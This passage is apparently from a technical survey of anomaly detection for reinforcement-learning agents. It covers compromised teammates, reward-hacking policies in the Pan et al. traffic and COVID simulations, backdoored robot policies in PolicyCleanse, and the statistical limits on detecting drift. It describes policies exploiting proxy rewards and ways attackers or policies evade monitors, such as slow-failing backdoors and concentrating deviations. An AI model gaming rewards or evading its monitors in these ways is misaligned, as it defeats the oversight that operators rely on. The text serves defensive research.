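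After the team has finished training, agent $i$ trains a recurrent network to predict the action probabilities $p_t$ of teammate $j$ from its own observations. At each step it compares the probability of the action $a_t$ that the teammate took with the probability of the most likely action, and averages the result over the last $w$ steps:

$$z_t = \log \frac{p_t(a_t)}{\max_a p_t(a)} \qquad\qquad c_t = \frac{1}{w} \sum_{l=t-w+1}^{t} z_l$$

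A score of zero means the teammate always took the most likely action. Agent $i$ raises an alarm when $c_t$ falls below a threshold $\beta$, so $-c_t$ is the anomaly score.

Dividing by the highest probability accounts for the predictor's confidence. If the predictor assigns 60%, 30% and 10% to three actions, the least likely one scores log(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. If it assigns 35%, 33% and 32%, the least likely action scores only −0.09, because no action is very surprising when the probabilities are nearly equal.

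Kazari and colleagues tested the scheme on four team tasks, with one compromised agent in each. Two were battles in the game StarCraft II, with teams of five and ten. In the third, three agents chased a prey, and in the fourth, five agents collected food on a grid. Against an attacker who controlled the agent's actions directly, the AUROC was between 0.979 and 1. Against one who manipulated its observations, it was 0.999 in both battles, 0.960 in the chase and 0.873 in the food task. Each agent needs a separate predictor network for every teammate, so a team of ten needs 90 networks, and the number rises quickly with team size.

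They also went further than most in defining an informed attacker. Theirs has access to every teammate's predictions and thresholds, and tries to reduce the team's reward as far as possible while keeping the expected score $\mathbb{E}[c_t]$ at or above $\beta$ at every step. This problem is too hard to solve directly because each score depends on a window of past actions. They replace it with an easier one, in which only a discounted total has to be high enough:

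$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} z_t\right] \ge \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the right-hand side is the total that an agent would reach by scoring exactly $\beta$ at every step. Every attack that meets the original condition also meets this one, and others may too, so the most damaging attack in the easier problem does at least as much damage as the most damaging one in the original. Solving the easier problem exactly would therefore give a defender an upper bound on the harm that an attacker can do under the original condition.

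Kazari and colleagues search for the attack by reinforcement learning, which may not find the worst one, so their measurements could understate the maximum damage. However, their definition of undetectable favors the attacker. It restricts only the average score, while a real alarm goes off whenever the actual score drops below the threshold, so an attack whose average is right at the threshold would often set it off. They report that the scheme limits the damage from attacks that are undetectable in this sense. This result is more useful to an operator than a high detection rate alone, because it covers attacks that get through.

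## Detecting a policy that has itself changed

Overwritten parameters, bad retraining or a planted backdoor can make a policy fail even when its sensors, its surroundings and the other agents are behaving normally.

Overwritten parameters are easy to detect. The operator can store a checksum of the approved policy, a short number computed from the whole parameter file, and recompute it regularly. If even one parameter changes, the checksum will almost certainly change too. But the operator can't use a checksum to tell whether retraining has made the policy worse, because retraining is expected to change it, or whether the policy was already bad when it was approved, because the checksum will still match. In those cases, the operator has to judge the policy by its behavior.

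Most of the detectors described so far are of little use when the policy itself has changed. A dynamics model does not flag bad actions that have their usual consequences, and if the reference data come from a bad policy, its behavior looks normal. The detector needs to compare the policy with an outside standard, most obviously another policy that people already trust.

### Policies that exploit a badly chosen reward

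Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained policies on proxy rewards, which are easier to measure or optimise than the true goal, then scored them by the true reward. In one of their traffic simulations, cars merge onto a highway from an on-ramp. The policy controls some of the cars, and a model of human driving controls the rest. The true reward favours short commutes, but the proxy favours a high average velocity.

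Small policy networks learned to merge by slightly slowing the other cars. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the ramp. Most of the traffic was already on the highway and no longer had to slow down, so the average speed rose. But the stopped cars stayed on the ramp, and the average commute became much longer.

In a COVID simulation, the policy decides each day whether to tighten, relax or keep the current social-distancing rules. The proxy reward leaves out the political damage from strict rules when people see few signs of infection. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept intensive-care use and average strictness low but caused the political damage missing from the proxy.

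Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards in four environments. With five of the proxies, the true reward fell as the policies became more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly at a certain network size. The proxy reward rose at the same point, so a monitor tracking the proxy would have recorded an improvement. In most cases the two rewards were positively correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation would have seen little reason to worry.

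In traffic control or an epidemic, the true reward may arrive rarely or never. Pan and colleagues therefore built Polynomaly, a benchmark in which a detector compares other policies with a trusted policy and classifies each as acceptable or problematic. People have verified that the trusted policy earns an acceptable true reward, though not the highest possible one.

### Measuring the distance from a trusted policy

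The unknown policy runs in the simulator. At regular intervals, the detector takes the state that the unknown policy has reached and computes the action probabilities of both policies there. If $P$ is the unknown policy's distribution, $Q$ is the trusted policy's, and $M = (P + Q)/2$ is their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{M(a)} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_a Q(a) \ln \frac{Q(a)}{M(a)}$$

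and the Hellinger distance, as Pan and colleagues define it, is

$$H(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_a \left(\sqrt{P(a)} - \sqrt{Q(a)}\right)^2$$

(Most textbooks use the name for the square root of this quantity.) Both are zero when the policies agree completely. When the policies have no action in common, the first reaches $\ln 2$ (0.693) and the second 1. For continuous actions, such as a car's acceleration, integrals replace the sums.

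Suppose the trusted COVID policy has an 80% probability of keeping the current rules, a 10% probability of tightening them and a 10% probability of relaxing them. Suppose the unknown policy has an 80% probability of tightening them, a 10% probability of keeping them and a 10% probability of relaxing them. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two policies is then 0.31, and the Hellinger distance is 0.33.

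Pan and colleagues measured these distances at every step of 32 COVID runs of 200 steps, and at every tenth step of five traffic runs of 270 steps. They then used either the mean or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest) as each policy's anomaly score.

The mean and the range detect different kinds of policy. If a policy's distance from the trusted policy is 0.05 at each of 200 steps, its mean distance is 0.05 and its range is 0. If another policy's distance is zero at 190 steps and 0.8 at the other ten, its mean is 0.04 and its range is 0.8. The first policy is slightly more suspicious when judged by the mean, but the second is far more suspicious when judged by the range.

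These are the AUROCs for all five tasks, where each case is a whole policy:

| Task | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, goals wrongly weighted | 7 of 10 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Highway merge, velocity measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Highway merge, velocity instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
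| Highway bottleneck, goals wrongly weighted | 9 of 12 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

The mean Jensen-Shannon score did best on the bottleneck task but slightly worse than chance on the COVID task, where the range of the Hellinger distance reached an AUROC of 0.881. The mean Jensen-Shannon and mean Hellinger scores had identical AUROCs on three of the five tasks, so the choice between mean and range mattered more than the choice of distance. The range may have done well on the COVID task because tightening the rules too early affects only a few days of a run, but Pan and colleagues didn't test this.

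Every detector had at least one task with an AUROC below 0.60. A designer who doesn't know how a policy will misbehave therefore has no good basis for choosing among them.

The tasks are also very small. The COVID task has six problematic and seven acceptable policies, which make 42 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.881 means the detector ordered 37 of them correctly. A detector with no skill would do at least that well about once in 90 tries, but the table holds 15 results, so one of them could easily be this good by luck. The 0.452 is also well within the range of chance, so it isn't evidence that problematic policies stay closer to the trusted one.

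### Why distance and harm can come apart

The trusted policy is only moderately good, so a better policy will also differ from it. In the arcade game Riverraid, which was not part of Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues rewarded policies for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks typically steered better and survived longer, so they scored more points, which were the true reward. As they improved, they would probably have differed more from a small trusted network.

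In the COVID results, the range detector scored one acceptable policy higher than five of the six problematic ones. Its best F1 was 0.923. With six problematic policies out of 13, that value is only possible if the detector flags all six and one acceptable policy. Its AUROC of 0.881 means that it ranked five pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy in the wrong order, and all five must involve that one acceptable policy.

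The measured distance between two policies also depends on how random their actions are. Suppose two policies draw a car's acceleration from normal distributions whose means differ by 0.1. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the squared Hellinger distance is 0.001. If both have a standard deviation of 0.05, it is 0.39, although the means still differ by 0.1. A detector may therefore rate a policy as more suspicious just because training has made its actions less random.

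A small distance doesn't guarantee safety either. A lander policy could copy the trusted policy for 495 steps and then shut off the main engine for the last five. Its mean Hellinger distance would be at most 5/500, or 0.01, but the lander would crash. The range would reveal this policy, but not one with a small, constant bias that slowly carried the lander off course. Using both scores would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

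The comparison also depends on how the trusted policy behaves in states that the unknown policy reaches. If the unknown policy stops its cars on the ramp, the trusted policy has to produce action probabilities for a situation that may never have occurred in its training. The distance there could be large or small for reasons unrelated to good driving.

A trusted policy can share the unknown policy's flaw, and then the distance between them stays small. Pan and colleagues used small or medium-sized networks as trusted policies because these earned reasonable true rewards without exploiting the proxy. For the task whose proxy replaced commute time with velocity, the trusted network had a single hidden layer of four units. A network that small may be a sensible standard for merging cars, but many harder tasks may have no simple policy that performs well enough to be used as a standard.

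Pan and colleagues suggest that a detector could also help during training, by penalising unwanted behaviour. They warn that the policy would then learn to defeat the detector, so the detector would have to withstand attempts to fool it. For example, a policy trained to keep its mean distance low could learn to concentrate its differences in the few steps where they earn the most proxy reward.

### Labels and thresholds in the benchmark

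One of the researchers labelled every policy as acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with those of the other policies. The benchmark left out the ambiguous ones. This makes the labels cleaner but probably also the task easier, because a policy with a middling true reward is likely to be a middling distance from the trusted policy.

In the ten-score example used earlier to explain AUROC, setting aside the four cases between 3.5 and 5 as ambiguous would have raised the AUROC from 0.88 to a perfect 1. In deployment, an operator has to decide about borderline policies too.

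Pan and colleagues also report the highest F1 that each detector reached at any threshold. An operator can't choose a threshold this way without a labelled set of bad policies. F1 also depends heavily on how many of the cases are problematic. A detector that flags every policy has a true-positive rate of 1 and a precision equal to the share of problematic policies. With $n$ problematic policies out of $N$, its F1 is

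$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{n}{N} \cdot 1}{\frac{n}{N} + 1} = \frac{2n}{N + n}$$

For the COVID task this gives 12/19, or 0.632. The table compares this useless detector with the reported results:

| Task | F1 from flagging everything | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Merge, narrow measurement | 0.720 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.720 |
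| Merge, velocity | 0.467 | 0.583 | 0.646 | 0.842 |
| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.857 |
| COVID | 0.632 | 0.706 | 0.750 | 0.923 |

In five of the 15 combinations, the best F1 was exactly what a detector gets by flagging everything. On the COVID task, the mean Jensen-Shannon score had an AUROC below chance but still had an F1 of 0.706. With 13 policies, seven of them acceptable, that F1 means it flagged 11, including five of the acceptable ones.

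Even the 0.900 on the bottleneck task is less impressive than it looks. It is only possible if the detector flagged all nine problematic policies and two of the three acceptable ones. An operator who used that threshold would reject most of the good policies. (The 0.646 and 0.842 on the velocity task can't result from any whole number of flagged policies, given seven problematic ones out of 23, so one of the published figures must be wrong or the calculation differed.)

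The policies within each task differ in network size, and larger networks were more likely to exploit the proxy. A detector that only counted parameters might therefore have done well, but Pan and colleagues don't report how one would have scored. Their results show that distance from a trusted policy carries some information about misbehaviour, but the benchmark is too small and too clean to show how well a detector would work in practice. They describe their detectors as baselines for others to improve on.

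### Backdoored policies

A backdoored policy is harder to catch, because until its trigger appears even its distance from a trusted policy looks normal.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2022), in *PolicyCleanse*, studied backdoors in two-player games between simulated robots. The trigger is a sequence of movements by the opponent. The attacker starts with two policies, one that plays to win and one that learned to lose as fast as possible, and then trains a single network to imitate both:

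$$\pi(s) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{fail}}(s) & \text{if the opponent has performed the trigger} \\ \pi_{\text{win}}(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The network has a memory, which lets it recognise a sequence of movements, 25 steps long by default. When the opponent performs the sequence, the victim falls over or stops competing.

Guo and colleagues compared the rewards of the losing and winning policies while the opponent moved at random. The losing policy did worse even then, but in their example the gap in cumulative reward became clear only after about 40 steps. A runtime monitor that tracks rewards would have a similar delay, and a humanoid robot may already have fallen by then.

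PolicyCleanse instead searches for the trigger before deployment. It trains a new opponent by reinforcement learning while the suspect agent stays frozen. The opponent acts for $N$ steps, 10 in the humanoid games and 40 in the game with four-legged robots called ants. It then does nothing for 50 steps while the method adds up the suspect agent's rewards. The opponent learns to maximise

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} -\gamma^t R_t + \gamma^N B$$

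where $R_t$ is the suspect agent's reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, and $B$ is +1,000 if the suspect agent fails during the waiting period and −1,000 if it doesn't. The wait matters because a backdoored agent takes time to fail. When Guo and colleagues varied its length in tests on a humanoid agent, detection improved up to 50 steps.

A humanoid fails when it falls over, and an ant fails when it collects unusually little reward. To set the reward threshold, the method runs the agent 500 times against a motionless opponent and finds the median reward over the 50 steps and the median absolute deviation from it. The alarm threshold is 4 × 1.4826 median absolute deviations below the median, which is equivalent to four standard deviations if the rewards are normally distributed. If an agent normally collected 100 points with a median absolute deviation of 10, the threshold would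 be about 41 points.

The search can miss a trigger from one starting position and find it from another, so the method repeats the search under many random starting conditions. It classifies the agent as backdoored if any search succeeds.

Guo and colleagues tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents in each of four games and classified all of them correctly. Individual searches were much less reliable, with success rates of at least 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. In a separate test, three searches per agent were enough to find every backdoor, but that can't be true of the hardest agents. At 11.6% per search, three independent searches would succeed only 31% of the time. Reaching a 99% chance would take 38 searches, so a careful auditor would plan for dozens.

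The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but each game's test included only 50 clean agents. If the true false-positive rate in one game were 5% per agent, a test of 50 agents would still produce no false alarms about 8% of the time.

It is also a little surprising, because one of the four games is the line-crossing game in which Gleave and colleagues' blocker usually defeated a sound runner. PolicyCleanse searches for movements that make an agent fail, so it could have found the same kind of weakness and reported it as a backdoor. The short acting phase may prevent this, because PolicyCleanse's opponent acts for only ten steps and then stays still, while the blocker could influence the runner throughout the episode.

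The full search takes about six hours on a single older graphics card, though it usually finds a trigger in about two and a half hours. It requires control of the suspect agent and its environment, including the rewards, but not access to the agent's parameters. It is therefore suited to checking an agent before deployment or after an update rather than at runtime.

An attacker who knows about PolicyCleanse can evade it. Guo and colleagues trained backdoored agents to fail more slowly, so that their rewards didn't drop enough during the waiting period to be detected. These agents escaped detection in all four games, but the attack became at least 19.6% less effective. In three of the games, the agents failed only about as often as they did without a trigger. Evading the defence therefore removed most of this attack's value, though Guo and colleagues accept that a better attack might evade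 detection and still do serious damage.

Reloading the approved parameters doesn't help when the approved policy contains the backdoor. Guo and colleagues retrained the agent on normal episodes and episodes that contained the triggers they had found, with the bad actions replaced by better ones. The repaired agents won at least 3% more often than agents repaired by an earlier fine-tuning method.

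Once the trigger appears at run time, comparing the policy's actions with those of a trusted policy should detect the change sooner than monitoring rewards, because the actions change before the losses build up. This only works if the trusted policy has a separate origin, since a copy of the backdoored policy would respond to the trigger in the same way. Neither study tested the combination.

The network's activations are another possible signal. A network that switches from winning to losing after a sequence of movements has to store a record of that sequence, so its internal memory should differ from what it holds in normal play. A detector of unusual activations might detect this difference, but it could also flag every unfamiliar opponent, as the model fitted by Gleave and colleagues would have done. A designer could at least use the triggers that PolicyCleanse finds to produce some backdoored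 episodes for testing such a detector.

### Comparing the reward with the real objective

If the operator can measure the real objective even occasionally, a gap between it and the proxy reward is direct evidence that a policy is exploiting the proxy. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, built a set of six detectors, two of which look for this gap. They tested the set on agents trained with five algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. The combined detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a true-positive rate of 81.7% per episode, for an F1 of 0.800. The table gives the F1 that remained when the researchers removed one detector at a time:

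| Detector removed | What it checks | Remaining F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | Ratio of proxy reward to true performance | 0.758 |
| Proxy optimisation | Correlation between the two over 50 steps | 0.759 |
| Objective misalignment | Unusual sequences of three actions | 0.787 |
| Exploitation patterns | Scores far outside the usual range | 0.789 |
| Reward tampering | Unusual statistics of the rewards | 0.792 |
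| Wireheading | Unauthorised access to the reward calculation | 0.796 |

The two most important detectors both need a measurement of the true objective. An operator who had that measurement at every step could monitor it directly, and one who didn't would lose both detectors. Shihab and colleagues don't report the result with both removed, but they list the need for a well-defined true objective as a limitation.

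Label quality matters as much here as it did in Polynomaly. Three experts labelled 2,156 episodes, and their agreement was high (a Cohen's kappa of 0.847, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). The detectors themselves labelled the other 13,091 episodes, whenever at least three of the six agreed. Shihab and colleagues rightly calculate precision and the true-positive rate only from the experts' labels, because measuring a detector against labels it helped produce would be circular.

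The researchers chose the detectors' thresholds using the same 2,156 episodes, although they describe holding out whole combinations of environment and algorithm for testing. If the experts judged episodes partly by the gap between proxy reward and true performance, a detector that measures the same gap would also have a built-in advantage. The paper gives the combined detectors' AUROC as 0.808 in one place and 0.863 in another.

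In January 2026 the researchers revised the paper and renamed it *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. Stress-testing an evaluator generally means changing something that shouldn't affect the score and checking whether the score changes. For the bouncing lander, a designer could remove the points for leg contact and recalculate the return. If most of the return disappeared, the policy had been earning it by bouncing. The 2025 version contains no such test, so its 78.4% and 81.7% figures are evidence for the six detectors, not for stress testing.

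The experts labelled episodes from training, when agents are still discovering exploits, and found reward hacking in 21.3% of those episodes. Given that share, the published figures imply a false-positive rate of about 6% per episode. If only 1% of a deployed policy's episodes involved hacking, the same detectors would have a precision of about 12%, or roughly seven false alarms for every correct one.

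## Why small shifts go undetected

PEDM, the ensemble of networks that scores each transition by its prediction error, catches large faults much better than small ones. In Cart-Pole, Nasvytis and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.94 when they scaled the agent's actions severely, but only 0.59 when they scaled them slightly, where 0.5 is chance. Much of that drop comes from arithmetic that applies to any detector.

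### What a single step can show

Suppose the anomaly scores of normal steps follow a normal distribution, and the designer sets the alarm threshold at the 99th percentile, 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If a fault raises every score by $d$ standard deviations, the share of faulty steps that trigger an alarm is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $2.33 - d$.

| Shift $d$ | Faulty steps that raise an alarm | AUROC per step |
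|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 0.53 |

At a shift of 0.1, the alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.3%, so about three quarters of the alarms during the fault would have happened without it. Lowering the threshold doesn't help. If it were set at the median, 50% of normal steps and 54% of faulty ones would raise an alarm.

### Adding up the steps

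A detector can do better by averaging. The average of $n$ independent scores has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the shift stays at $d$. Suppose the designer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss. The threshold then has to be 1.645 of the smaller standard deviations above the normal mean and 1.645 below the faulty one, so

$$d = \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n = \left(\frac{3.29}{d}\right)^2 \approx \frac{10.8}{d^2}$$

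Detecting a shift of 1 standard deviation takes this test 11 steps, and detecting a shift of 0.1 takes 1,082, more than two lander flights of 500 steps. In the benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, faults start at step 166, which leaves 334 steps, so the smallest shift the test could catch in the same flight is 0.18 standard deviations.

Real scores are rarely independent. If each score has a correlation of 0.9 with the next one, 0.81 with the one after that, and so on, the variance of a long average grows by a factor of

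$$1 + 2\,(0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3 + \dots) = 1 + 2 \times 9 = 19$$

and the number of steps grows by the same factor. A shift of 0.1 then takes about 20,600 steps, or 41 flights.

A small, constant shift is hard to detect because it looks like slow noise. If the fault instead pushed the score up on one step and down on the next, the detector could alternately add and subtract the scores. This would cancel most of the slow noise, and detecting a shift of 0.1 would take only about 65 steps. Gradual sensor drift is therefore especially hard to detect in a system whose normal behaviour also varies slowly.

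A cleverer test can't escape this. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a paper on detecting the point where a language model starts to make things up, sets out the classical limit. If a detector runs for an average of $\gamma$ steps between false alarms, its average delay after a sudden, lasting change is at least about

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0)}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the faulty distribution $P_1$ from the normal one $P_0$. It measures how much evidence one faulty step supplies on average, and for the shifted scores it equals $d^2/2$. An operator who accepts one false alarm per 100 flights has $\gamma = 50{,}000$, which gives a minimum average delay of about $21.6/d^2$ steps: 22 for a shift of 1, and more than 2,100 for a shift of 0.1. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a survey of the field, Lorden showed that CUSUM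 reaches the limit as false alarms become very rare. *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (2025) derives a limit for runs of a fixed length. For normally distributed scores, it also grows in proportion to $1/d^2$.

The designer can still choose which signal to monitor. Doubling $d$ cuts the number of steps needed to a quarter, and a better signal can far more than double it. In the earlier tilt example, sensor noise of 1 degree raised the average Mahalanobis score from 1 to 1.04, a shift of 0.028 standard deviations that would take about 13,500 independent steps to detect by averaging. The same noise would push the squared prediction error above its normal 99th percentile on 86% of steps.

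### Squaring a small error makes it smaller

PEDM and many similar detectors square the prediction error, which helps with large faults and hurts with small ones. Suppose a steady wind pushes the lander a little further at every step than the dynamics model predicts, by $b$ standard deviations of the model's normal error. A detector that averages the errors with their signs gets a shift of $b$. The squared error, in the same units, has a normal mean of 1 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the wind raises its mean by $b^2$. The shift is therefore $b^2/\sqrt{2}$, and the number of steps needed is about

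$$n \approx \frac{10.8 \times 2}{b^4} = \frac{21.6}{b^4}$$

For a strong wind with $b = 3$, squaring enlarges the shift from 3 to 6.4. For a light wind with $b = 0.1$, squaring reduces the shift from 0.1 to 0.007, and the detector needs about 216,000 steps instead of 1,082. This probably explains part of the gap between PEDM's results on severe and minor faults.

Averaging signed errors only works if the fault keeps pushing in the same direction. An engine that is 10% too strong pushes the lander too far left when the policy steers left and too far right when it steers right, so the signed errors largely cancel. A designer who expects such a fault could multiply each error by the commanded action before averaging, so that the errors have a consistent sign.

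### When only the correlation changes

A fault can also leave the distribution of single readings exactly as it was. Nasvytis and colleagues built such a fault from random noise. Normally, each noise value is independent of the ones before it. After the fault begins, the noise follows

$$Y_t = \phi\, Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is new random noise and $\phi$ sets how much of the previous value carries over (0.95 in their illustrations). In a second version, the value from two steps earlier carries over instead. The overall size of the noise stays the same. A partly broken joint might have a similar effect.

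Each policy was trained with uncorrelated noise present, so only a change in the noise's correlation counted as a fault. In the simplest test, the observation was a single number of pure noise. PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 when the noise was correlated with the previous step and 0.50 when it was correlated with the step before that. PEDM could hardly have done better, because the best prediction of uncorrelated noise is always its mean, whatever the last reading was. A model trained on such noise therefore predicts the mean every time, and its squared error depends only on the size of the next reading, which the fault doesn't change.

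The fault shows up in the correlation between successive readings. If the readings have mean 0 and variance 1, the product of two successive readings has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in normal operation. After the fault, the average rises to 0.95, a shift of almost one standard deviation, but a one-step prediction error does not measure this product.

Nasvytis and colleagues propose DEXTER, a general detector for such patterns. It takes the last ten values of each number in the state and computes many standard time-series features, such as the number of peaks, the median, the correlation between values a few steps apart, and the strengths of different frequencies. It then scores each number's features with a separate isolation forest and averages the scores. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the training data at random values until each point is alone. Unusual points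 tend to end up alone after fewer splits, so fewer splits mean a higher anomaly score.

The table gives the AUROCs at the medium of three noise levels. In each pair, the first figure is for correlation with the previous step and the second is for correlation with the step before that. Acrobot is a jointed arm that has to swing its tip upwards.

| Where the noise was added | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|
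| Noise only, no task | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.89 / 0.83 |
| Cart-Pole observations | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.89 / 0.90 |
| Acrobot observations | 0.52 / 0.54 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Reacher observations | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.63 |
| Cart-Pole's true state | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
| Reacher's true state | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.70 |

In the noise-only test, which has only one noise level, DEXTER with a CUSUM alarm set to go off in 1% of normal episodes detected the change after 19.8 steps for the first kind of correlation and 28.0 for the second. PEDM with the same kind of alarm never detected it. DEXTER did less well in Reacher, especially when the noise altered the arm's actual state. Because DEXTER analyses each number separately, it can also miss faults that change only how the numbers move together. Nasvytis and colleagues leave noise that is correlated across several numbers for future work.

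### Why DEXTER does better on minor faults

DEXTER detects ordinary dynamics faults less well when they are severe than when they are minor, the opposite of PEDM. In Cart-Pole, its AUROC was 0.72 to 0.76 for the five minor faults and 0.55 to 0.71 for the severe ones. For scaled actions, it fell from 0.76 for the minor fault to 0.64 for the severe one, while PEDM's rose.

Nasvytis and colleagues had expected this, because DEXTER needs a longer stretch of data to extract its features. A severe fault can topple the pole before the ten-step window fills with faulty steps. Even if the pole falls 12 steps after the fault begins, nine of the 12 windows ending in that time contain some normal steps. PEDM can respond to the first faulty transition. With CUSUM alarms, PEDM detected a severe outside force after 1.1 steps on average, while DEXTER never detected it.

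The isolation forest may add to the problem. It places its splits within the range of the training data, so a feature just outside that range follows the same path as one far outside it. The score therefore stops rising as the fault grows, while a prediction error has no upper limit. This would explain a plateau but not a decline. The short episodes can't fully explain the decline either, because DEXTER also did worse on four of the five severe faults in Reacher, where the arm can't fall over.

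Nasvytis and colleagues report the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever is larger, so their published values can't be below 0.5. PEDM's 0.59 for minor scaling could therefore stand for an AUROC of 0.41, which would mean that faulty steps tended to score lower than normal ones. A detector that raises an alarm only on high scores would miss them.

This may have happened with a minor offset to the actions in Cart-Pole. PEDM's published AUROC was 0.82, yet with a CUSUM alarm it never detected the fault. The true AUROC may have been 0.18, or normal episodes may have varied so much that the alarm threshold ended up very high. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

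DEXTER's results on minor faults are also oddly uniform. Across five faults in two environments, all ten AUROCs fall between 0.71 and 0.76. Something the tests share might explain part of this. For example, the faults always last until the end of the episode, so a score that drifts during normal episodes could help separate faulty episodes from normal ones. In the later tests by Prashant and colleagues, DEXTER's AUROC for altered physics averaged only 0.58. The noise-only test is better evidence for the method, because uncorrelated noise has no drift that could help detection.

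Nasvytis and colleagues suggest running the two detectors together. That makes sense because PEDM can catch a sudden, severe fault within a step or two, while DEXTER can catch a weak one that persists.

### A fault that grows slowly

Many sensors drift rather than fail all at once. In the preprint *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) asks how fast the drift has to be for a detector to detect it. The experiments used four simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Walker2d and Hopper). A neural network predicted each robot's next observation, and the anomaly score was the squared prediction error.

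Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps. After 300 normal steps, Hong began adding an error to the velocity readings. In the linear version, the error grew as $\varepsilon t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the error began. In the periodic version, it was $\varepsilon \sin(2\pi \cdot 0.01\, t)$, which completes a cycle between $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ every 100 steps. The intensity $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.0001 to 0.5. Three types of detector monitored the score. One required several consecutive high readings of a smoothed score, one tracked the variance over 50 steps, and one compared the unsmoothed errors with a high percentile of the normal ones.

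For linear drift, detection jumped from almost 0% to almost 100% within a narrow range of intensities. The boundary depended on the robot and on the detector's settings:

| Robot | Intensity at the boundary | Size of the error after 700 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Hopper | 0.007–0.012 | Usually fell first |

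Hong attributes the sharp boundary to the prediction model, but the way small shifts scale is enough to explain it. If the shift in a squared score is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, a test with a 5% false-positive rate goes from catching 10% of cases to 90% when $\varepsilon$ grows by a factor of 2.8. Such a rise looks abrupt over the 5,000-fold range that the experiments covered.

The boundary also depends on episode length. A linear drift too small to detect after 700 steps will be ten times as large after 7,000, so a detector that misses it in a short test may well catch it in longer use. In many cases, drift below the boundary had not yet grown large enough to detect, although Hong describes it as absorbed into normal variation.

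Larger prediction networks barely moved the detection boundary. Hong argues that a more accurate model doesn't help because the detectors measure errors relative to their normal spread. This follows only if greater accuracy reduces the effect of the drift as much as it reduces the normal error. The networks also differed less in accuracy than their sizes suggest, so a large change in the boundary was unlikely. In HalfCheetah, the normal squared error fell from 0.254 with the smallest network to 0.145 with the largest, which reduces the typical error by about a quarter.

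### Is periodic drift really undetectable?

Hong claims that periodic drift can't be detected from prediction errors at all. The detection rate was indistinguishable from zero for every robot, detector and intensity. Hong attributes this to the positive and negative halves of each cycle cancelling out, which leaves the score with no information about the drift.

That explanation doesn't work for a squared score. Errors of +0.5 and −0.5 average zero, but their squares average 0.25. Over a full cycle, the squared sinusoid averages $\varepsilon^2/2$, so any effect the drift has on the squared prediction error does not cancel between the two halves of the cycle.

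The two kinds of drift also differed greatly in size. At the same $\varepsilon$, the linear error grew to $700\varepsilon$, while the sinusoid never exceeded $\varepsilon$. Averaged over the 700 steps, the squared linear error is about 327,000 times the squared sinusoid. As further evidence, the preprint reports that the variation in HalfCheetah's prediction error rose to 201.6 times its normal power under linear drift but stayed at 0.8 times normal under periodic drift, both with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. By the end of that test, the linear error had reached 7, while the periodic error never exceeded 0.01. To match the linear error's average squared size, a sinusoid would need an amplitude of about 5.7, more than 11 times the largest that Hong tested.

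Size doesn't fully explain the missed detections, though. The most sensitive detectors missed the strongest sinusoid, even though its peak of 0.5 was larger than the final linear error at the lowest boundaries for Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. This is probably because the sinusoid changed slowly, by at most 0.031 per step. Like the constant tilt offset described earlier, a slowly changing error is nearly the same in successive readings, so most of it cancels out of the prediction error. A faster oscillation of the same size would produce larger prediction errors.

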